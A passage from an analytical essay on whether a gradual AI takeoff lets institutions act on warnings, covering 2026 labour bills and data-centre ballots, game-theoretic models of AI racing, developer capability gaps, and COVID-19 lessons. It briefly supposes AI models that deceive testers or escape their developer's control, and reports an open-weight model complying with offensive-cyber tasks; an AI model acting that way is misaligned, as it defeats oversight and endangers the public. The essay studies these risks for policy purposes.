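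The most ambitious of the unemployment bills came from Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, in October. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, sets out its main terms:

- Unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks, up from a maximum of 26 in the current standard, once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%.
- Gig workers and others outside the ordinary system would get a "jobseeker's allowance".
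- People who lost their jobs to technological change could receive up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrained.

The longer benefits would start only if unemployment rose to more than twice November's rate of 4%, so Wyden was preparing for a labour shock well before one happened. That should encourage anyone who doubts that politicians can act on a forecast. But the bill was unlikely to pass, because Democrats lacked a Senate majority when he introduced it.

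Others wanted a share of the industry's profits. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public wealth fund, paid for by a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, and President Trump's interest in government stakes in them. The largest American union federation sought guarantees that employers would not use AI to lay people off or cut their pay. National Nurses United, which represents more than 225,000 nurses, wanted a veto over any technology affecting patient care. These demands, like the measures governments take in Bostrom's example, would not stop a company from training a dangerous model.

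Opponents of data centres had far more success. Cameron quotes a count by J.P. Morgan Asset Management in which voters went against development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures involving data centres in 2026. They did so partly because data centres use a lot of water and electricity and employ few people once built, and Garekar reports that utility bills near some of them have risen by as much as 267% over five years. Fear for jobs added to the anger, and in some races data centres also became a symbol of the cost of living.

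Geography probably helps explain why the local votes succeeded while the labour bills stalled. Garekar points out that AI job losses are spread thinly across the country, unlike the factory closures that devastated whole towns in the Midwest. A data centre, by contrast, is built in one place, where the neighbours already know one another and the county can refuse a permit.

### Absorbed effort or a wider coalition

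One interpretation of events in 2026 is that anger over jobs and electricity is taking up effort needed to address catastrophic risk. Legislators have limited time, and a benefits bill is easier to explain to voters than a limit on training runs. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Garekar that either party could gain if it convinced the public that it had the right approach to AI. A party might achieve that with retraining grants alone, and then have little reason to take on catastrophic risk, which is a harder and less familiar problem.

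On the other reading, the same anger builds a coalition that also restrains dangerous development. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one harm from AI usually adds to concern about others, and cites Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not kept people mobilised, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with closer harms such as job loss and damage to mental health. If they are right, catastrophic risk would never have attracted a mass movement on its own, so other causes had less effort to draw away from it.

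The members of such a coalition all want AI to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want AI development slowed but not stopped. A truck driver, a nurse and a safety researcher could all support that, although they would disagree about which systems to slow first.

The data-centre votes are the best evidence for this reading, but their effect on dangerous development may be small. Suppose total computing power would double every year without local opposition, and opposition keeps it 20% below that trend. Developers would then reach any given level of computing power about four months late.

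The delay to the most dangerous work could be even shorter. A developer short of computing power can keep its largest training runs going by serving fewer customers, or it can build in a county that wants the tax revenue. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, expected the backlash to bring higher costs and further delays, but Cameron reports that she thought efforts to slow construction before the election had been temporary or had "struggled to advance". METR also found that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, which is another reason not to expect too much from restrictions on construction.

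Whether immediate harms crowd out concern about catastrophe probably depends on the policy. Broad restraints on AI, such as limits on data centres, can draw support from everyone who is angry about AI. A rule that requires developers to halt training after a failed safety test does little for a laid-off designer or a family with a high electricity bill, so its supporters need to win attention for it separately. The climate studies suggest that most people would still favour such a rule if asked, even during a labour shock, but that far fewer would be thinking about it. Federal action on catastrophic risk has also faced obstacles unrelated to labour bills, so its slow progress alone is not evidence of crowding out.

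A coalition can also break up when some of its members get what they want. A town may drop its objections if a data centre developer pays for its own power supply, and a union that has won a guarantee against layoffs may stop campaigning. Some proposed remedies would give people a reason to want AI to grow. Wyden has proposed taxing data centres to raise money for workers, and Sanders's fund would depend on the value of AI companies. If millions of households came to rely on that income, shutting down a leading AI developer in response to a warning would threaten their payments as well as the developer's profits.

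## Whether competition leaves anyone free to stop

Americans who want AI slowed can put pressure on American companies, but they have no political say over Chinese ones. A developer may believe a warning and still carry on because it expects a rival to build the dangerous system anyway. In such a race, developers or states cut safety effort to avoid falling behind. If the pressure to race is strong enough, even a warning that everyone believes might not stop any of them.

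### Why a gradual takeoff may keep rivals close

In a fast takeoff, the first developer to reach the critical point might be too far ahead to catch before its rivals noticed. In a gradual takeoff, no single step puts any developer far ahead, and rivals have years to hire the leader's engineers, study its products and buy the same chips. Cotton-Barratt and Ord saw some advantage in this because it spreads power more widely, but it also leaves several developers close enough to overtake one another by cutting corners.

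Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which AI raises economic output, and the extra output pays for computing power and data for better AI. A developer that pauses loses sales to its rivals, so it will have less to spend when it starts again.

Developers can see how near the others are, too. They publish test scores when they release a model, and independent testers rank the results.

Bostrom and colleagues write that developers in a race may invest less in safety research, refuse to wait while engineers install and test control methods, and avoid methods that use a lot of computing power or make the AI perform worse. The refusal to wait matters most for acting on a warning, because the natural response to an alarming test result is to stop until somebody understands it.

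### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, turned this problem into a simple game. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and five quantities decide what happens:

- **Number of teams, *n*.**
- **Capability, *c*.** This is how good a team is at building AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
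- **Safety, *s*.** Each team chooses its precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- **Chance of disaster.** The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- **Enmity, *e*.** A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

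The maximum capability, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Taking complete precautions lowers a team's score by one point. If µ is 10, the most skilled team will usually win however careful it is, but if µ is 0.1, a mediocre team can beat the best one by taking slightly fewer precautions.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick (a Nash equilibrium). That choice depends on what the teams know. For example, two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2 might by chance have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.3.

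If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both take complete precautions. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it would also add a point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team was going to win anyway. These effects cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut safety, and the chance of disaster is zero.

In this case, if each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the weaker one 0.65. The stronger team wins, with a 20% chance of disaster.

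If both teams know both capabilities, the gap between them determines the outcome. If the stronger team planned a safety level of 0.5, for a score of 1.1, the weaker team could beat it with a safety level just under 0.2. The weaker team would then have almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to losing because it places no value on a rival's victory. The stronger team therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster but keeps the weaker team from overtaking it even by dropping every precaution.

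In general, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the weaker team's capability had been 0.4, the gap would have been 1.2 and the leader could have taken full precautions.

Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might assign, the formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
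|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the danger here, as one would expect. Less obviously, more information about capability raises it too, which Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low, but a team with low capability seldom wins. When every team's capability is public, even a very skilled leader takes large risks if the runner-up is close.

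In this model, ignorance of capabilities is never worse than knowledge of them. But if enmity is low and skill matters little, making everyone's capability public can be safer than keeping that knowledge private.

### What the model implies for a gradual takeoff

In this model, the danger depends on the size of the gap relative to the enmity. A gradual takeoff narrows the gap and lets everyone see it, which would by itself increase the danger, but it may also reduce enmity. A company has less reason to gamble if it loses three months of sales by coming second instead of its independence. If a takeoff halved both the gap and the enmity, the leader's safety level would not change.

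The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead assume that a team's chance of winning rises with its lead. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory much more likely. In their model, public information is safer than private information except in highly decisive races, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less. Albert Einstein, for example, later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

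It is hard to say how decisive a gradual takeoff would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, because developers know what effort will achieve. That describes gradual AI progress well. But if each new model is only slightly better than the last, a small lead may not win anything permanent. They also find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more to everyone's safety. In a gradual takeoff, the losers' systems would be in use too, so their precautions would matter a lot.

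A more basic difference is that the teams choose once and the race ends, whereas developers in a gradual takeoff release many models and can respond to what their rivals did last time. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that do this and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about information. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so mutual restraint is harder to sustain.

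The second model seems the better guide to a gradual takeoff. Published scores may still encourage racing, because they show how close the competition is but not what each company has in its laboratory.

### Could shared danger end the race?

Some people expect evidence of danger to reduce the pressure to compete. Rivals have less reason to race for a technology that may destroy whoever gets it first, so those who see the same evidence should find it easier to agree to stop.

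This argument changes the racing model's assumption about enmity. With an enmity of 1, teams consider defeat as bad as disaster. Suppose a warning persuades both teams that disaster is far worse, and they value success at 1, defeat at 0 and disaster at −1. Defeat is now halfway between the other two, which is mathematically the same as an enmity of 0.5. The stronger team in the example can raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. If the teams valued disaster at −3, the stronger one could take complete precautions.

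A real warning might achieve more than one in the model, where the teams already know the exact odds of disaster and a warning can only change how much they mind it. Real developers disagree widely about the odds, and some could learn from a warning that they had badly underestimated them.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to two countries that can each pause or race. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the countries think a catastrophe would do little harm compared with losing, both race. If they think it would be harmful enough, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these extremes, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader may pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

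The two countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, and a gradual takeoff is likely to keep them that way. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a stable pause are limited now but becoming more likely as concern grows.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees. If a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, the harm lowers the payoffs from racing and from waiting by the same amount, so it does not affect the choice between them. By this argument, even a serious AI disaster would not deter the survivors from racing, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

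An example shows where the two arguments differ. A developer values winning at 1 and losing at 0, and a catastrophe would reduce its payoff by *D*. Whoever launches first creates a 15% risk of catastrophe.

- If the developer launches, it can expect 0.85 − 0.15*D*.
- If it waits and its rival launches, it can expect −0.15*D*.

Launching is better than waiting by 0.85, however large *D* is. But suppose waiting would let the rival take more care and cut the risk to 5%. The developer could then expect −0.05*D* from waiting, which is better than launching if *D* is above 8.5.

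Evidence of danger therefore restrains a developer only if the developer thinks stopping would make the world safer. Tan accepts that two sides might choose restraint before a race begins, but thinks that once it is under way, each will assume the other will accelerate. If that is right, a warning in the middle of a gradual takeoff may come too late to change anyone's mind about racing, even if catastrophe is still years away.

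In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two competing firms can slow down, but only if the danger is large enough. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and the risk of one rises as AI gets further ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. When the risk is high, only restraint is stable.

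Firms that care only about profit can have reason to keep racing unless the risk of disaster is alarmingly high. Suppose that racing makes both firms' profits grow at a continuous rate of 40% a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as the firms can. Slowing down to match it reduces their growth by 20 percentage points a year. Restraint is then more profitable only if racing carries at least about an 18% chance of disaster each year. Concern for anyone else would lower that threshold, but the example suggests that firms would need a very persuasive warning to stop for commercial reasons alone.

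*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that government officials could also tolerate a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI if they thought lagging behind a rival was unacceptable.

People in a laboratory version of the race did not respond much to risk either. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices increased the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often participants chose the unsafe option. Participants were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so.

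Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was less robust. Both findings came from analyses the researchers had not planned. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment did not test whether a shared danger leads rivals to cooperate. The experiment suggests that a developer may watch its rivals more closely than its own risk estimates.

### What happens if only one developer stops?

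*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares stopping alone with stopping together. In an illustrative calculation, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. A common limit on the computing power they devote to research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

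Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an existing scenario instead of estimating them, so the comparison is more useful than the numbers. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the world gets much less of the safety benefit. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, would still leave a 54% chance of catastrophe.

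Stopping together requires each developer to know that the others have stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers firms that would stop if and only if their rivals did. If they cannot monitor one another properly, each waits for the others to stop first. AI companies' 2026 proposals to pace development together would face this problem.

### How close the developers are

The leading developers were very close in autumn 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists scores on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. On 23 October, Anthropic's best listed model scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 55, and the best listed models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. In the racing model, gaps this small would leave a leader little room for precautions unless enmity was low.

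New models arrive quickly enough to change the ranking of developers several times a year. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3, the version before K3.1 Pro, only in July. A developer that skipped one release cycle to investigate a warning could drop from first place to fourth.

Moonshot also planned to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, whereas people can use a closed one only through its developer. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

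The size of this lag depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI finds that the lag in general capability has averaged 4 months since January 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Public tests may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. Closed developers also have unreleased models, so their true lead is probably longer than published scores suggest.

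Even so, a lead of about three months does not allow for a long pause. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would use up almost half of it.

Gan finds that, in theory, if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real open-weight releases come late and omit much of the underlying research, so they help rivals catch up without removing the reward for being first.

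### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety rules include exceptions for this situation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

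Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a similar clause. It applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. This reasoning is close to Tan's argument that a shared danger cancels out.

With such clauses, companies openly admit the pressure they face, and they may keep a promise with a public exception longer than an absolute one that they could quietly drop. But the clauses also let the least careful developer near the frontier influence how careful the others have to be. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks, but it refused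 none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. If models like it cross a danger threshold, other companies could use their exceptions just when a warning called for more care.

Governments are also trying to keep AI from their rivals. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and China drafted its own export controls on AI technology in October 2026.

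Export controls on models do little to widen the gap between open and closed ones, because anyone can keep using weights that are already available. They also don't limit what developers build at home. They might make companies more secretive, which would make a joint pause harder to verify. But officials who had to decide which models were too dangerous to export would gain some of the expertise needed to restrain models for safety.

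### Would safe systems have too small a lead?

Even if the leading developers are careful, less careful ones may soon catch up. Some people think this could make a gradual takeoff worse than a fast one. The first powerful AI systems might be aligned, but a short head start over unaligned systems would give them little advantage, and safety measures would probably hold them back. Institutions would have to keep preventing unaligned systems, or quickly shutting them down, until the aligned ones gained a decisive advantage.

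The first part of this argument is sound. If an AI system's power grew in line with the economy, a three-month lead would make it 4% more powerful than its rival during a four-year doubling, and 19% more powerful during a one-year doubling. At the 3,000% annual growth that Christiano associates with a fast takeoff, the same lead would make it 2.4 times as powerful.

How long the lead lasts then depends on how much precautions slow the leader. If they slow a careful developer's progress by 10%, a careless rival three months behind needs 30 months to catch up. If they slow it by 25%, the rival needs only 12 months. Institutions that take two years to respond would act before the rival caught up only if precautions slowed progress by less than 12.5%.

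An attacker may not need a model as good as the defender's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, another model from Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. A defender with a better model may find and repair a flaw first, but an attacker with a weaker model could still exploit it before the repair reaches users.

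But the comparison with a fast takeoff assumes that the leader's system is safe. If it is not, a huge lead is the worst possible outcome, and close rivals might be the only ones able to contain the system. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the first powerful system in a fast takeoff is safe. A gradual takeoff is then worse only if safe systems and institutions have less than a 30% chance of containing the unsafe ones. Nobody knows either number, but the extra years of research in a gradual takeoff should help with both safety and containment.

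A fast takeoff would not avoid the race either. Developers could be just as close to each other beforehand, because the winner would gain a large lead only after the takeoff began. They would also have more reason to cut corners, since the winner would take everything. The small-lead argument is therefore a good reason to want careful developers further ahead, but it does little to support a preference for a fast takeoff.

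Open-weight models make it much harder for institutions to do what the argument requires. A government can order a company to switch off a closed model, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. If a frontier model's release revealed a serious danger, institutions would have about three or four months to act before anyone could download a similar model, assuming open-weight models stay as far behind as they are now.

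## Whether institutions under strain respond worse to warnings

In early 2020, Western governments had at least a month of clear warning as COVID-19 spread in China before it took hold in their own countries, and most did little in that time. Governments might similarly waste the three or four months they would have to act on a dangerous AI model before an open-weight equivalent appeared.

The pandemic also bears on the narrower question of whether strain makes institutions worse at using warnings. Some governments were already dealing with other emergencies when the virus arrived, and the pandemic then strained all of them for two years while new warnings kept coming.

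### A month of notice

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020) wrote that people expect gradual AI progress to let institutions learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem is serious. She argued that the pandemic had offered all of these opportunities and that most of the world's institutions had failed to use them.

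Governments had experience of SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but its lessons applied poorly to COVID-19. People could spread COVID-19 without symptoms, so a country that screened travellers for fever would miss many carriers. General AI may likewise differ from the weaker systems before it. For example, testers who have only worked with models too weak to deceive them will have learned little about catching one that can.

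Western countries had at least a month to stock up on protective equipment and expand testing, but most did neither. Experts had also been warning of a coronavirus outbreak for years. Krakovna found this especially discouraging because the precautions were cheap and the danger was widely recognised. The danger from advanced AI is less tangible, so she expected governments to find it even harder to act on.

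Agreement came late too, and in March 2020 many people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". Anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before there was a consensus and risk seeming to overreact. Krakovna expected the same with AI, where people who dismiss the danger often seem like prudent sceptics and those who want early action seem to be panicking.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later reached a similar verdict on the UK. Its chair, Baroness Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month" in a statement on the *Module 2 Report*. The governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew that up to 80% of the population would catch the virus in a reasonable worst case. According to the *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, modelling suggests that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, or 48% of the first wave's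 total.

The warning was less clear at the time than it looks now. The UK did so little testing that ministers could not tell how far the virus had spread, and the health department gave them misleading assurances that the country was ready. A government receiving an AI laboratory's test results might also have to rely on too little testing and misleading assurances.

Krakovna hoped that a slow takeoff might produce better institutions, as competent ones replaced those that could not keep up. But she feared "an increasingly chaotic world" in which institutions failed and nobody built better ones quickly enough. Unless more competent institutions were in place by the time general AI arrived, she was not sure a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one.

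Her evidence supports only part of that fear. Western governments wasted February 2020 before the virus had disrupted them, so their failure shows how badly institutions can respond in fairly ordinary conditions. This is a reason to expect slower responses in general, but we cannot use it to estimate how much turbulence would add to the delay.

### Two months or several years

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the pandemic was a poor guide to a gradual takeoff. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus, but Shah expected decision-makers to have several years with AI.

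A delay does more harm when the danger grows quickly. If infections double every four days, they multiply more than 30,000-fold in 60 days. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* estimated that the computation needed to match a given AI model falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall by only about 17% in 60 days.

But governments acted in two months partly because they were in a crisis. Shah doubted that AI would produce a comparable moment, and thought warning signs might not lead to action aimed at existential risk. Without a crisis, response times might be closer to the years that ordinary legislation takes.

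Shah also expected fewer surprises in the most important area, misalignment, than governments faced in the pandemic. The pandemic brought problems they had not dealt with recently, such as long stay-at-home orders and a worldwide shortage of masks. AI's effects on society may be even stranger, but he argued that the underlying causes of misalignment will probably change little as systems get stronger, so researchers can study them in weaker systems and have solutions ready.

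Raemon replied that governments had failed at problems that they already understood and that needed no new science. Shah accepted that this weakened his point about surprises. The objection matters because the continuity argument assumes that people fix a problem once they see it.

Shah's third reply was that AI safety aims at prevention, by keeping dangerous systems from being deployed at all, whereas governments in 2020 were trying to limit the damage from a virus that was already spreading. He said he would be pessimistic about any plan that relied on noticing a failure in a powerful system and then quickly mobilising institutions.

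Krakovna answered that people can also prevent pandemics, for instance by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories more secure. Prevention still needs governments, though. A developer can study the causes of misalignment without waiting for legislation, but it cannot make its rivals use the solutions.

One participant in the discussion expected some AI companies to be appropriately cautious, as New Zealand and Singapore had been, and others to lack the political will. But caution would protect an AI company's customers less than it protected New Zealanders. New Zealand could close its borders while other countries failed, whereas a careful AI company cannot protect even its own customers from a careless rival's system.

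Barnett thought the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff more than a gradual one, because the virus had been irrelevant to most people until it suddenly dominated their lives. In a gradual takeoff, AI would already be doing a lot of economically important work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna doubted that this would alarm people about stronger systems, since a helpful household robot might reassure its owner.

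She accepted part of Barnett's criticism. She wrote that the response in 2020 best matches a takeoff lasting months, while the general level of readiness before 2020 better matches a gradual one. This seems right, and it means that for a gradual takeoff, the lost month matters less than the years in which governments knew a pandemic was likely and left their preparations unfinished.

### Politics and practice

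The cryptographer Wei Dai was more pessimistic than Krakovna. Dai predicted that AI risk would become politicised, and that dangerous AI would easily find human "allies" who would help block an effective response. Better institutions would then require large reforms to democratic politics. Dai argued that people would already have found and applied any easy fixes for political dysfunction, because the problem is so familiar.

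The first half of this prediction has begun to come true in the United States, where YouGov found that worry about AI ending humanity had risen among liberals but not conservatives. The second half is harder to judge because AI companies and their customers already have reasons to oppose restrictions, and an AI system could benefit from their opposition without recruiting anyone.

*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a post that looks back on the whole pandemic, also expects misinformation and politicisation as soon as AI affects real politics. Its forecast is milder than Dai's. It expects partial solutions, with neither a ban on advanced AI nor the worst outcome, because societies usually respond to crises in a middling way. One reader asked how this helps if humanity also dies in the middling outcome. A government that acted a week late on COVID-19 lost many lives but got another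 chance in the autumn, whereas a government that lost control of AI might not get one.

Those further chances are the best evidence on whether institutions improve with practice. In a later comment on her post, Krakovna wrote that governments had generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which gave her some hope. The inquiry's findings on the UK, set out below, are more mixed.

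| Threat | Notice the UK's governments had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, early 2020 | Clear signs that the virus was spreading abroad | Locked down on 23 March, at least a week late |
| Second wave, autumn 2020 | Predictions from early in the pandemic | England tried weak restrictions before a second lockdown, while Scotland avoided one through quick local measures |
| Alpha variant, late 2020 | A more transmissible variant was foreseeable | Kept plans to relax the rules for Christmas until infections were critical |
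| Delta variant, spring 2021 | Experience of the earlier waves | Delayed relaxing the rules so that more people could be vaccinated |
| Omicron variant, late 2021 | Advisers had repeatedly named vaccine escape as the biggest strategic risk | Brought back restrictions without a detailed plan for such a variant |

The UK's governments handled a wave well only after roughly a year and three serious failures, and by then they had vaccines. Hallett called the repeated failures of 2020 "inexcusable" because data and testing had improved a lot since the spring. The outcome with Omicron still depended partly on luck. She concluded that the consequences would have been disastrous if the variant had been as severe as earlier ones.

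Krakovna was hopeful only about warnings similar to those institutions have already faced. She thought disasters involving narrow AI might give them useful practice. She pointed out that the virus may have come from a laboratory, but that as far as she knew, this possibility had not led to any significant new effort to ban the riskiest virus research. Governments had become better at dealing with new variants but had done much less about the next pandemic.

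### What kind of strain?

The pandemic comparison mixes up at least three situations, and the evidence on each is different:

- A shock can itself be the warning, as when one wave of infection shows that another could follow, or an AI-assisted cyberattack shows what a stronger model could do.
- An unrelated shock can compete with the warning. A war or an election crisis might occupy the officials who would otherwise be reading a laboratory's test results.
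- Strain can last for years without a peak, as in a hospital system that is full every winter.

### A shock that is also the warning

Kulveit's hope that crises open policy windows goes back to the political scientist John Kingdon. His 1984 theory, as summarised in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), describes three separate streams: problems competing for attention, solutions that people have already worked out, and politics, which includes the public mood and the balance between parties. A window opens when the three come together.

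For AI, the problem could be a model that escaped its developer's control, and the solution could be a draft law on halting dangerous training runs. According to the theory, alarm about the problem is not enough without a solution and a government willing to adopt it. In a labour shock, the most readily available solutions would probably be retraining grants and longer unemployment benefits.

Kingdon also introduced the term "focusing event" for a crisis that pushes a problem onto the agenda. Thomas Birkland later defined a potential focusing event more precisely, as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the US Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings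 also draw attention, but they seldom change policy, because opposing sides quickly offer competing accounts of the problem.

DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues tested how well COVID-19 fitted this pattern. They compared case numbers for several diseases with mentions of them in the Congressional Record and the *New York Times* over 103 quarters, from 1995 to 2020. COVID-19 dominated both publications far more than SARS, Ebola or bird flu had. But it was not really a focusing event by Birkland's definition, because it reached the United States weeks after its discovery, it spread everywhere, and officials knew about it before most of the public did.

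By August 2020 Congress had passed eleven laws in response to the pandemic, including a $2 trillion relief package. They all dealt with its immediate effects, without changing existing institutions to prevent a similar crisis. The pandemic also slowed Congress. From March to June it held only three series of votes, all on COVID-19, and put off its other legislative business. DeLeo and colleagues, writing during the emergency, thought deeper reform would probably come later.

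A crisis can therefore create an opportunity for relief more easily than for prevention, at least while it lasts. Birkland (2009) adds that disasters create pressure to "do something", and the resulting action may not help with the next danger. The United States remade much of its emergency management after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then failed badly when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

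Economists have studied a related idea, that economic crises make governments adopt reforms they would otherwise avoid. In *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, Mahmalat and Curran (2018) call this one of the most widely accepted ideas in its field, but say nobody fully understands how crises lead to reform.

*Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021), one of the larger tests of whether crises prompt reform, found little evidence that they do. Using data from 70 countries between 1973 and 2006, it compared how seven areas of economic policy, from farming to banking, changed in the five years beginning with a financial crisis and at other times. Crises had no significant effect on reform in democracies. The paper suggests that they leave democracies politically unstable and divided, which produces stalemate. Autocratic governments reversed earlier reforms in several sectors, perhaps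 to please powerful interests that might otherwise overthrow them.

Other studies disagree, and the severity of the crisis may explain part of the difference. *Crises, Reforms and Ideology* (Fidrmuc and Mayes) describes research in which extreme inflation tended to come before improvement, while moderate inflation did not. If AI followed this pattern, moderate disruption might be the worst amount, because it would keep officials busy without forcing them to change policy. *Crises, What Crises?* (Campos, Hsiao and Nugent, 2006) studied trade and labour reforms in more than 100 countries and found that political considerations mattered more than economic crises.

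These results apply only loosely to AI, because "reform" in most of this research means freeing markets, whereas a law against dangerous training runs would restrict one. Saka and colleagues (2018) found that governments tend to intervene in financial markets after a crisis, but that these interventions were temporary. The interventions counted as a reversal of reform, even though the governments were acting. The finding of stalemate in democracies is more worrying for AI policy, because a divided legislature would struggle to pass either a restriction or a liberalisation.

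### A shock that competes with the warning

The best evidence that unrelated events can change what governments do comes from disaster relief. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 to see whether the United States was less likely to send help when American news programmes were covering other news, such as the Olympic Games. The timing of the Olympics is unrelated to how badly an earthquake's survivors need food, so any difference must come from the competition for attention.

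About 20% of disasters received American relief. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the chance of relief fell by three percentage points when other stories took up 2.4 more minutes at the top of the news. The effect was largest for disasters that were only just newsworthy.

The climate studies found that a competing crisis reduces attention more than worry. In this case, the loss of attention changed an official decision. Governments would probably notice a spectacular AI disaster whatever else was happening, but they might overlook an ambiguous test result on a busy day, and most warnings about AI so far have been more like the test result.

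British pandemic preparations show how a competing shock can take up officials' time as well as their attention. In October 2016 the UK ran Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic that produced 22 lessons, which officials were supposed to address by 2018. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), 14 were still incomplete in June 2020, three months after the first lockdown began.

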